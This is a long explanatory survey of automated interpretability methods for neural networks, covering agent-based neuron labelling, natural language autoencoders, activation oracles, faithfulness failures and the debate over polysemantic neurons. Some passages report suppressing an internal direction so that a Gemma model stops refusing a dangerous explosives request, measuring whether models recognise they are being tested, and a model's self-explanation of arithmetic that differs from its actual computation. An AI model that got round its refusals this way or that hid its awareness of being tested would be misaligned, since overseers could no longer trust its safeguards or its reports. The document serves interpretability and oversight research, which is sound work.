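A description written from a fixed set of examples is limited by those examples. A researcher who suspected that a neuron responds to dogs would test it with images of other animals and of dogs in odd places, and software can do this too. Atkinson and Feucht describe MAIA, an agent that studies image models and is built on a version of GPT-4 that can process images. It can retrieve the images that activate a neuron most, generate new images from a text prompt, edit them, look at the resulting activations and plan the next experiment. Its developers tested it on artificial neurons they had built to respond to known things. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of an older, single-step method, and marginally preferred them to descriptions by people who had the same tools as MAIA.

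Such tests are more convincing when the right answers are already known, and researchers have run tests of this kind on text as well. SASC, another method that Atkinson and Feucht cover, has a language model summarize the phrases that activate a unit, then write new text to match the summary. It then checks whether the new text activates the unit. On artificial units with known meanings, SASC recovered the right description 88 per cent of the time, and about 67 per cent when its developers added noise or restricted the phrases it could draw on. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that the higher figure overstates the method's accuracy, because the phrases came from the same dataset as the artificial units.

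Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, extend the experimental approach to language models. Their agent keeps several rival descriptions of a unit. For each description, it writes twelve prompts that should activate the unit and twelve similar ones that shouldn't, then runs them through the subject model. It ranks the descriptions on seven measures, including versions of detection and fuzzing, looks at where the leading ones fail, and writes new descriptions. If two quite different descriptions do about equally well, it reports the unit as polysemantic.

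The ordinary procedure had labelled one unit "Knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". The agent noticed that the texts were in informal French, and all four of its revised descriptions mentioned this and ranked above the original. For another unit, "coding snippets and equations" and a description about medical research remained close in the ranking, and the agent flagged this.

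The overall results are weaker than these cases. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised description came first for 64 to 83 per cent of units, depending on the language model behind the agent. But each original was compared with four revisions, so a revision would come first 80 per cent of the time if all five were equally good. With GPT-4o mini, the model they tested on the most units, the original came first 34 to 39 per cent of the time, more often than any single round of revision. Revisions exceeded 80 per cent only with Claude 4 Sonnet, which was tested on just 60 units. The figures do not show that revision improves the typical description, although the French example shows that it can repair a bad one.

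The agent can also search for units related to a given concept. To find units related to Spanish, for example, it compares activations on Spanish prompts with activations on other prompts and keeps the units whose activations differ most. In a test on a small Gemma model, it found a direction connected with explosives. When Marin-Llobet and Ferrando suppressed that direction, the model no longer refused a dangerous request about explosives but still refused an unrelated one. This evidence is causal, but it comes from only a handful of prompts.

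### Stricter languages and self-description

Describing neurons in English introduces errors, partly because English is vague. Two readers can disagree, for example, about whether a passage counts as "expressions of understanding". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found high error rates even in OpenAI's most confident descriptions, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* reports that many common scores stay the same after massive changes to the labels. Atkinson and Feucht quote Huang and colleagues' suggestion that explainers might do better to write in a language with exact rules, such as a programming language.

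*Semantic Regexes*, a paper from October 2025, proposes a compromise between plain English and exact text patterns. A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that programmers use to search text for a certain sequence of characters. A semantic regex adds elements that match a meaning, and modifiers that restrict the context or combine patterns. It would describe the "stop" unit as the exact word "stop" after "don't" or "won't", which leaves little room for disagreement. The paper reports that these descriptions are about as accurate as English ones, and shorter and more consistent. Their fixed structure also lets software compare them, for example to measure whether units in later layers need more complicated patterns. However, an element such as "words about medicine" still needs a language model to decide what matches it.

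Other researchers have changed the explainer. Paulo and colleagues mention a method that needs little compute, in which the subject model describes its own units. Researchers ask it what a placeholder word means and insert the unit's vector where the model would normally process that word. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (November 2025) goes further and trains models for the task on answers from older interpretability methods. The trained models could describe units that were not in their training examples, and a model generally explained itself better than a different model could, even a more capable one. A model trained this way learns to reproduce the older methods' answers, including their mistakes.

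### Translating an activation into text

The tools discussed so far describe a unit across many inputs. A newer group describes everything a layer holds on one token of one text. Someone who wants to know why a model gave a strange answer may find this more useful than a catalogue of its units.

Activation oracles are language models that take an activation vector from the model being studied and answer questions about it in English. Their training is limited to questions whose answers researchers already know. For example, if a user asks a chatbot to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics, researchers can take an activation from later in the conversation and train the oracle to answer, from the vector alone, a question about how the assistant is engaging the user.

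Natural language autoencoders do not need known answers. Slava Chalnev and a team at Anthropic invented the method independently, according to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's version, which consists of two language models made from copies of the subject model. The verbalizer receives an activation vector and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor tries to reproduce the original vector from those paragraphs alone. English replaces the learned dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes.

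Training starts with an imitation stage, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense when it receives a vector in place of a word. Claude Opus 4.5 reads many texts and describes what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. In the main stage, the verbalizer describes new activations and receives a higher reward the more closely the reconstructor recreates the original activation from the description. The reconstructor improves at the same time.

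The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained. For an activation *h*, a reconstruction *ĥ* and the average activation *h̄*, it is

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

If always guessing the average vector gives a squared error of 10 and the reconstructor's squared error is 3, the fraction of variance explained is 0.7. The imitation stage reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished systems for three Claude models reach 0.6 to 0.8.

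This objective doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the meaning of the words. However, the writing quality of the descriptions declined steadily during training.

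Editing a description tests whether it matters to the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 rhymes "grab it" with "rabbit", as an earlier Claude model did, the verbalizer already mentions a rabbit at the line break. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation at the line break. The model then ended its line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another experiment, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, and the model gave them even though the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more common. This is better evidence than the rhyme because the edit doesn't contain the output it produces. However, the researchers report that the original behaviour was fragile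 and did not seem to recur through Claude's public interface.

The method has found faults in models. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to English messages. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and before anything in the message clearly suggested it. From these descriptions, the researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated question with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

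### Errors and inventions

The same verbalizer regularly produces false claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran it on a text about Korean historical records, its description falsely stated that the text mentioned a particular chronicle. They found such claims at a "substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred on neighbouring tokens were true more often than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for their themes and check any important finding with another method.

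These error rates cover claims about the input text because the researchers can check those. They can't check in the same way whether the model suspects a test or intends to deceive someone. Even when a description is wrong about the text, that doesn't prove it is wrong about the model's computation. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* considers a description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe. The description is probably wrong about the computation too, but nobody can rule out that the model represented dogs at that point.

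Fraser-Taliente and colleagues handled this problem indirectly for one important question, whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and counted a response if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. This happened in 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions and in more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 test sets. On 7 of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate tended to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, and rose when they pushed the model's activations towards the idea of being tested. The measure therefore responds as it should, but a rate of 20 per cent does not mean that the model assigns a 20 per cent probability to being tested.

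Activation oracles have similar faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own and found that rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10 per cent in either direction. One oracle gave a confident but invented explanation about memorable brand names when asked why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did. The training recipe was minimal, so better oracles may do better. The researchers find an oracle's inventions harder to spot than a verbalizer's, because a question suggests a plausible answer. An oracle's "yes" to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" may be a guess prompted by the question, whereas a verbalizer that mentions Russian has had no such hint.

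In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested the method on a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, using questions with known answers. In one test, the model had to state the historical period of a book, a writer's native language or a blogger's age group. It was nearly always more accurate when it read a few of the verbalizer's descriptions than when it read the text itself. The descriptions may have brought out knowledge that the model could not state when asked directly. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that verbalizers in general are full language models and may draw conclusions that the activation does not contain. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites results in which explanations drew on the verbalizer's processing instead of the subject model's.

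Bazzani and Mossing also found a way to partly reduce invented claims. For a short final phase of training, they used a second language model to check the descriptions, rewarding claims it could verify and penalizing false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but when they did it from the start, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. With ordinary training, all their test scores improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, the descriptions contained less about the historical period of a text and the methods the model used on mathematics problems, even though the reconstructions kept improving.

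This happens because a description can identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* gives an example from Chalnev's version, whose descriptions were specific enough to pick out the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Yet simple linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector, were better than the descriptions at telling what kind of activation it was. A verbalizer that quoted the input word for word would also help the reconstructor while revealing nothing about the computation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see some quotation, although the limit of about 500 tokens per description prevents the verbalizer from copying longer texts in full.

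The descriptions reflect some of the structure inside activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activations to form analogies, such as one that leads from Paris to Rome. The verbalizer mostly named the target of the analogy and rarely the word they had subtracted. They could also reuse a verbalizer on lightly retrained versions of its subject model, and the reconstructions became noticeably worse only for the largest model.

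The verbalizer describes the content of an activation but not the steps that produced it. Researchers use circuit tracing to find those steps, as Anthropic's team did to check some of its findings. No one can see which part of a vector led to a given sentence in the description. The verbalizer also produces roughly 500 tokens of description for every token of text, so the team considers it impractical to cover a whole transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens.

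### The tools side by side

| Tool | What it takes in | What it puts out | What its score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 procedure | Texts that activate a neuron strongly | A short description | How closely predicted activations follow the real ones |
| Detection | A description and a mixture of passages | A yes or no for each passage | Whether the description picks out the passages that activate the unit |
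| Fuzzing | A description and passages with marked words | A yes or no for each passage | Whether the description picks out the right words |
| Intervention scoring | A description, and text written with and without a change to the unit | A gain in log probability | How well the description fits the unit's effect on the output |
| Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent | A unit, or a topic to search for | Rival descriptions and a record of the tests | Average rank on seven measures |
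| Semantic regexes | Texts that activate a unit | A structured pattern | How well the pattern predicts when the unit is active |
| Models trained to explain themselves | A question about the model's own internal parts | An answer in English | Agreement with older interpretability methods |
| Activation oracles | One activation and a question | An answer in English | How often the answer is right when researchers know it |
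| Natural language autoencoders | One activation | A few short paragraphs | How closely the reconstructed activation matches the original |

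## When a readable explanation is false

An explanation is plausible if it makes sense to a reader and agrees with the examples the reader has seen. It is faithful to the extent that it matches what the subject model computes. Three passages in which a neuron is active on "Wednesday" are enough to make the label "days of the week" plausible. The label is faithful only if the neuron also responds to the other six days, stays inactive on everything else, and affects the model's output in a way related to days.

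Feldhus and Kopf, citing several recent studies, conclude that explanations written by language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful. The wording also depends heavily on the prompt and the explainer model, even when the unit being explained is the same.

### Labels that cover too much or too little

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested 300 randomly chosen descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons that had scored at least 0.8 in OpenAI's test. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put each one in a new sentence. On average, the neurons activated on only 64 per cent of these phrases. The researchers also searched a large body of text for phrases that did activate each neuron, and the descriptions covered only half of them. For example, the neuron labelled "days of the week" did not activate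 on one instance of "Thursday" and did activate in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

The descriptions had an average F1 of 0.56, with a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50. Descriptions assigned to neurons at random scored zero, so the real ones do contain information. But OpenAI's score did not predict which of the 300 descriptions were better, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. This is partly expected, because all 300 had high OpenAI scores, which left little variation to correlate.

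Huang and colleagues also show how a bad description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", so half of what the label covers is wrong. OpenAI's score used five passages that activated the neuron strongly and five random ones. The mistake affects the score only if at least one of the random passages contains "2001". If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent, and otherwise the score stays perfect.

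A second set of experiments tested whether the neurons affect the model's output as their labels suggest. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001 and "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, copying its activation from the first prompt into the second should change the answer from 2024 to 2001. The researchers ran these tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's labels. No single neuron changed the answer in any task, so they compared groups of neurons. On most tasks, the neurons with the best-scoring labels for a concept had no more effect than the same number of random neurons. Labels about numbers did better than chance, but much worse than a simple method that picks neurons whose activity follows the relevant words.

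These results come from a 2019 model and a 2023 explainer. Most of the neurons were probably polysemantic, so no short label could have been right for them. Some labels were also too vague to be wrong, and more than 30 per cent contained the phrase "related to". Evaluation has since improved. Feldhus and Kopf describe frameworks that test a description against both the inputs that activate a unit and the unit's effect on the output. In one of these frameworks, people judge whether that effect agrees with the description. Feldhus and Kopf add that most automated scores still measure only correlation.

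### Rare units and false alarms

False alarms are a bigger problem than an error rate suggests, because most units are inactive on nearly all text. Suppose a unit is active in 100 of 100,000 passages, and predictions based on its description are correct 95 per cent of the time, whether or not a passage activates the unit.

| | Unit active | Unit inactive |
|---|---|---|
| All passages | 100 | 99,900 |
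| Description predicts activity | 95 | 4,995 |
| Description predicts no activity | 5 | 94,905 |

The description predicts activity in 95 + 4,995 = 5,090 passages, and the unit is active in 95 of them, so the precision on ordinary text is about 2 per cent. If a researcher had tested the same description on 100 active and 100 inactive passages, there would have been 95 correct predictions of activity and 5 false alarms, for a precision of 95 per cent on that balanced sample.

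The false alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.1 per cent for even half of the predicted activity to be real. Many units are active less often than this one. The dictionary entries that Paulo and colleagues studied are active in fewer than one passage in 10,000, so the same 95 per cent accuracy would give a precision below 0.2 per cent.

A score can account for the false alarms a predictor would raise if a topic were rare. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) matches units to the topic tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange. It uses a version of F1 that counts false alarms as if every tag applied to one text in 1,000, however common the tag is in the data. A predictor that is right on 95 per cent of texts with a tag and 95 per cent of texts without it would score about 0.04, compared with 0.95 on ordinary F1 with balanced data.

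### Patterns that disappear on other texts

A description can also be accurate for all the texts a researcher used and fail on others. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from BERT, a Google language model that turns a sentence into a vector. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer had a different theme in each dataset. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, they asked about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. A researcher who saw only these questions would have labelled it a neuron for song titles. In Wikipedia, the top sentences were about historical events and began with a date, and in a collection of novels they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

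Neuron 221 was not unusual. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in the top sentences for 80 per cent of the neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

The patterns in neuron 221's top sentences aren't enough to show that it is polysemantic and really does respond to songs, dates and pockets. Bolukbasi and colleagues repeated the exercise with random directions, which are arbitrary combinations of all the neurons, and both annotators found patterns for 82 per cent of them. A random direction has no special role in the model, so a pattern in the top sentences can't be evidence that the model uses a direction to represent something.

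"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" explains the illusion by the way BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space, and within a region similar sentences lie close together. The sentences in a dataset that lie furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be close together and alike. Similarly, the northernmost settlements in Norway are mostly fishing villages and those in Italy are mostly Alpine ones, but "north" doesn't mean fishing or mountains.

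Some directions in BERT do have a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues found words that became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation increased, sometimes in several datasets and sometimes in only one. They recommend testing any interpretation on more than one dataset. Their detailed study covered only 25 neurons in one layer of an old model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in current systems. But the usual procedure for labelling units still starts from the examples that activate a unit most strongly in a single dataset.

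### Good scores from an untrained network

If automated interpretability finds what a network has learned, it should find much less in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this on open language models from the Pythia family with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained sparse autoencoders on the ordinary models and on versions with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then described a sample of 100 entries from each autoencoder's dictionary and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

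In many settings the scores were about the same for the trained and random versions, and for the largest model the curves overlapped. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of both about equally well. Scores were near chance only in a control condition, where Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with fresh random numbers every time the word occurred, so the model had no consistent input.

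Before any training, when the largest model tested still had random weights, one entry was active on the word "papers". The explainer wrote that the word refers to written documents such as academic papers, court documents or printed materials. This description is at least partly true, because the entry does respond to "papers", and a scoring model can use it to pick out the right word. But the network has learned nothing about documents, and the entry responds to "papers" only because the network gives that word the same vector each time.

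A little algebra shows how random weights can preserve such a pattern. Recall the toy activation made of 2 × "bridge" and 1 × "San Francisco". If a layer multiplies it by a matrix *W* of random weights, the result is

*W*(2 × bridge + 1 × San Francisco) = 2 × (*W* × bridge) + 1 × (*W* × San Francisco)

The vectors for the two entries have changed, but there are still only two and their strengths are the same, so an autoencoder trained on the output can find them again. Real layers also apply functions that this calculation leaves out. In experiments on small artificial networks, Heap and colleagues saw signs that random layers may even make activations sparser, but they don't claim to know which effect explains the results in language models.

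A different measurement did separate the networks. For each entry, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely its activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where *p* is each token's share of the entry's total activation. With logarithms to base 2, an entry that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers. In the random models it was generally lower and did not rise, because most entries responded to one word or a few. Only the trained models had entries that were active on many different words and still fitted their descriptions well.

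Sparse autoencoders do find something in trained models that they don't find in random ones, as Heap and colleagues say. The title of their paper overstates the results, since the scores differed more in the smallest models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer. But a good average score doesn't by itself show that the tool has uncovered something the network learned. A developer who reports such an average should also report the average for a random network of the same size.

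### Many explanations for one network

All the failures so far involve evidence that was too weak. Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) whether strong evidence would leave only one explanation. They used networks so small that they could list the possible explanations and test each one.

The main example computes XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several programs can do this. One computes "A or B" and "A and B", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "only A" and "only B", and outputs 1 if either is true.

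| A | B | A or B | A and B | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The programs give the same output for every input but use different intermediate steps. To explain how a network computes XOR, we need to know which steps it uses, and one might expect its activations to be enough to identify them.

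A neuron's activations often fit more than one explanation. In an invented example, a neuron's activation is 0 when A and B are both false, 1 when only one of them is true, and 2 when both are true. The neuron computes "A or B" if an activation of 1 or more counts as "true", but "A and B" if only 2 does. Both readings fit the neuron perfectly, and the next neuron may have two readings for each of them.

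Méloux and colleagues' XOR network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR without error. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of more than 45,000. They also started from two candidate programs and looked for places in the network where each could be running. To test each placement, they swapped activations between inputs, much as in the experiment with years, and required the network to respond exactly as the program would. Both programs passed, in a total of 159 placements.

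Larger networks had more circuit interpretations, with the median rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but adding gates beyond about four did not reduce it further.

Some of this multiplicity is harmless. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same program in different parts of the network. If the network contains two mechanisms that can each perform the task, the only mistake is to present one of them as the whole explanation. But two programs with different steps that fit the same neurons can't be reconciled this way. McCracken and colleagues argue that different explanations of modular addition describe one procedure at different levels, but that doesn't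 apply here, because Méloux and colleagues kept the level of description the same.

It's an open question whether the result carries over to language models, which have to do far more with each neuron. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so the problem is not confined to logic gates. They admit that their networks differ drastically from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, since in their experiments simplicity did not narrow the candidates to one.

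One response is to stop requiring a unique explanation and accept any that lets people predict and control the network. Physicists similarly use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which give the same predictions but describe different underlying quantities.

The same issue came up in a dispute about causal tests. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues argued that changing a model's activations can open a dormant pathway, which the model does not normally use, so that a false explanation appears to pass the test. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, answered that by this definition even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov's group had trained and evaluated the method. According to Méloux and colleagues,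 Wu's group also pointed out that their explanations still predict and control the model. That is a fair defence if the goal is to steer a model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model does when nobody intervenes.

### A model's account of its own arithmetic

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used circuit tracing to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two groups of features working in parallel. One group estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

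The tracing showed that Claude added 36 and 59 by a different method from the one it described. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, as children learn to do at school. That method is correct, and a reader would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

The model could have given this explanation without hiding anything. Its training text is full of explanations of carrying, so a description of carrying is a likely continuation of the question, but it learned its own method of addition without any text that describes it. The example shows that a correct answer and a sensible explanation of it can come from different processes. It can't show how often such explanations are wrong, and the tracing only approximates the model's computation. The tools that translate activations into text don't rely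 on the model's answer, though they make other errors.

### Comparison with simpler methods

If a unit's description is right, the unit should be useful. Amplifying a "Golden Gate Bridge" unit should make the model write about the bridge, and the unit's activity should reveal when a text mentions it. Anthropic demonstrated the first with Claude 3 Sonnet, but asking the model to mention the bridge would also make it write about the bridge.

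*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with such alternatives at steering and concept detection, using two versions of Google's Gemma 2. The 500 concepts for each task came from existing lists of autoencoder labels. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that contains the concept but ignores the instruction gets zero. For detection, the methods had to distinguish texts that contain the concept from texts that don't, including hard cases that use the same word in another sense.

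Prompting was best at steering, followed by finetuning (further training of the model's weights). A very simple method called difference-in-means was among the best at detection. It subtracts the model's average activations on texts without the concept from its average activations on texts with it, and it needed only 144 labelled texts per concept. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task. Wu and colleagues were not neutral, since they also introduced their own method, which did well on both.

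Feldhus and Kopf report that Google DeepMind researchers reached a similar result in 2025, finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations. But Wu and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which autoencoders performed very well at stopping a model from writing regular expressions in its code.

Defenders of autoencoders reply that AxBench tested the labels as much as the units. If an explainer gives a unit the wrong name, amplifying that unit will produce the wrong concept even if the autoencoder works well. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had chosen for their forum posts. They also discarded units that seemed to have little influence on the output and set the steering strength separately for each unit. Steering then came close to the AxBench result for LoRA,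 a form of finetuning that trains relatively few parameters, but remained below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

Jørgensen and Hansen's result supports the view that many of the failures in AxBench came from bad labels. However, they kept only the 50 best matches between units and tags, whereas AxBench started from a list of concepts and took whatever unit was labeled with each concept. They have shown that good units exist and that better labels help people find them, but the typical automatic label may still be as poor as AxBench suggests.

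None of these comparisons measures faithfulness directly. Prompting can control a model's output well without explaining anything about the inside of the model. A unit may also detect a concept accurately without causing the model to write about it, in which case steering would fail even though a label based on the unit's inputs was true. But the comparisons do rule out the argument that the labels must be right because they are useful, at least for tasks where a simpler method does better.

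### What better testing can fix

Comparing a score with that of a random network takes little compute, as does repeating a test on a second dataset, but finding false alarms in units that rarely activate takes a lot. To be 95 per cent confident that a description's false alarm rate is below one in 1,000, a researcher must test it on about 3,000 passages where the unit is inactive and find no false alarms. Testing the more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way would require at least 90 billion judgments by a language model. Researchers can still do this for the few units on which an important conclusion depends.

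Testing on more kinds of text makes an undiscovered exception less likely but cannot rule one out, because nobody can list all the texts a language model might receive. This matters most where someone might deliberately look for exceptions, or where a model is used in situations its developers did not foresee. Researchers can also catch a model's false accounts of itself, but only with a method that does not rely on what the model says, and that method also needs testing.

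More tests of the same kind won't help researchers choose between the explanations of the XOR network, because it has only four possible inputs and the competing explanations were already right on all of them. Researchers need a stricter standard. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for every state of the network and give a causal reason for each part it leaves out. If several explanations still remain, whether that matters depends on their purpose. Someone who only wants to predict the output can use any of them, but an engineer who disables one circuit to remove a behaviour may find that another circuit still produces it.

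## Whether single neurons have meanings that people can recognise

A description of a neuron can be wrong because the explainer worked badly or because the neuron has no single role. For several years, most researchers favoured the second explanation. In October 2026, one of the people who had done most to establish that view publicly abandoned it, and a dispute followed over how much of the disorder comes from the networks and how much from the tools used to study them.

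### The older case against neurons

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others published *Zoom In*, a paper about circuits in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. It described neuron 4e:55, which responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars, and a car detector that seemed to spread its signal over several neurons for dogs. Olah and Cammarata interpreted this as superposition, meaning that the network stored the car signal across unrelated neurons and later neurons would recover it. In the model's last layer they found almost no neurons they could interpret.

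Neurons in language models seemed harder to interpret. In 2023, an OpenAI project started by Cammarata labelled the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and by its most generous measure only about 1.7 per cent of them (roughly 5,200 of 307,200) were interpretable. In the same year, Bricken and colleagues rated the neurons of their one-layer transformer on a scale from 0 to 14. The median score was 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

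These results helped persuade researchers to train sparse autoencoders. If a network packs concepts together arbitrarily, researchers learn nothing from seeing which concepts share a neuron. They have to separate the concepts with a second network before studying the first.

### A V shape

Cammarata now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argues that he and his colleagues misread their own examples. When he looked again at the images that activate 4e:55 and asked what single thing they might all show, he saw a V shape, which is the outline of both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he saw this in about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the model. The neuron also responds to the corner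 of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes suppress it.

Seeing a pattern quickly proves little, since annotators in the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns even in random directions. The V-shape description has better support because it also predicts when the neuron should stay inactive. According to Hindustan Times, the neuron does not respond to the face of a dobermann, which the older description, "animal faces and cars", would have wrongly included. But the older description was partly right. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

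He also rejects the circuit in which the network is said to represent cars using dog neurons. If it did, some later neuron would have to respond to that combination of neurons, and he finds none that does. He knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

His experiments with the last layer of InceptionV1 are more informative than either example. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design changes meant to help deep layers learn. Between 99 and 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, individual neurons in the small versions should have responded to unrelated things. Instead they had broader meanings. For example, a small version had one neuron for all cars, while a larger version had separate neurons for many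 kinds of car. This counts against superposition as the explanation for InceptionV1, although it relies on Cammarata's own judgement of which neurons are easy to interpret. It also concerns image models, which are much smaller than current language models.

### Related meanings in one neuron

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization. As a neuron develops during training, it starts responding to related meanings as well. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated, but watching it develop would show how one led to the other.

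In other cases the neuron has one meaning and the tool misses it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that seemed to have several unrelated functions. Many of these turned out to be cases where the next word was "boat", which the tool could not detect because it used only the preceding text. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, quotes a similar case from the essay, in which a neuron responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses in an encoding that looks like random characters. When Cammarata decoded the addresses and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" there too.

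The "pr" neuron looked polysemantic only because nobody had decoded its inputs. The "iy" neuron does respond to different things, and Cammarata claims only that they are not an arbitrary mixture.

### Why 1.7 and 90 per cent are not comparable

The essay's most widely quoted estimate, from a preliminary audit of the open language model Qwen3-32B, is that about 90 per cent of the model's "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Cammarata estimates that another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

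In many current models, a neuron can be strongly positive on some inputs and strongly negative on others, and each of these sides is called a pole. Poles exist because the neuron computes two weighted sums instead of one. It passes the first sum, called the gate, through a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, then multiplies the result by the second sum. If the sums are 3 and −2, the gate becomes about 2.86 and the neuron outputs about −5.7. If they are −5 and −2, the gate becomes about −0.03 and the output is only about 0.07.

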